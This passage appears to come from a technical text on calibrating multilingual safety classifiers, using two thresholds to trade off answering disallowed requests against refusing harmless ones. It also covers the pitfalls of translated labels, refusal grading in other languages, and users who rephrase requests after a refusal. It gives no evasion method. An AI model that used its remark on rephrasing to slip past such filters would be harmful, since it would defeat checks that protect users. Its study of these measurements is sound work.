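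With labelled examples in each language, the developer can use two thresholds to control how often the system answers disallowed requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The developer sets the lower threshold using disallowed examples and the upper one using harmless examples. The system answers requests that score below the lower threshold and refuses those that score above the upper one, and a person reviews the rest. In a language where the classifier is weak, the gap between the thresholds will be wide and more requests will need review, as with per-language abstention thresholds. If the developer skips the review and refuses everything in the gap, the system will refuse more harmless requests.

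Translating English examples is risky for some categories because what counts as disallowed can vary between places, as the toxicity labels in RTP-LX did. Judgements probably vary less for requests for help with a serious crime than for insults. A classifier could match the translated English labels perfectly and still refuse texts that local annotators consider harmless, or pass texts that they consider toxic. The RTP-LX labels record judgements of toxicity, not refusals, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a deployed system makes either error.

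Measuring the errors directly requires test requests in each language, both disallowed ones and harmless ones that resemble them. It also requires a grader that can recognise refusals in that language, because the model may refuse a request that the classifier lets through. A grader that mistakes an evasive Swahili answer for a helpful one would overstate the number of disallowed requests answered, and one that overlooks a helpful passage after an apology would understate it.

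People who want a disallowed answer may change their requests after a refusal, so later requests may not resemble the calibration sample even within one language. For example, a threshold calibrated on last month's disallowed Swahili requests guarantees a miss rate only for requests like those. Ordinary questions mostly don't have this problem.
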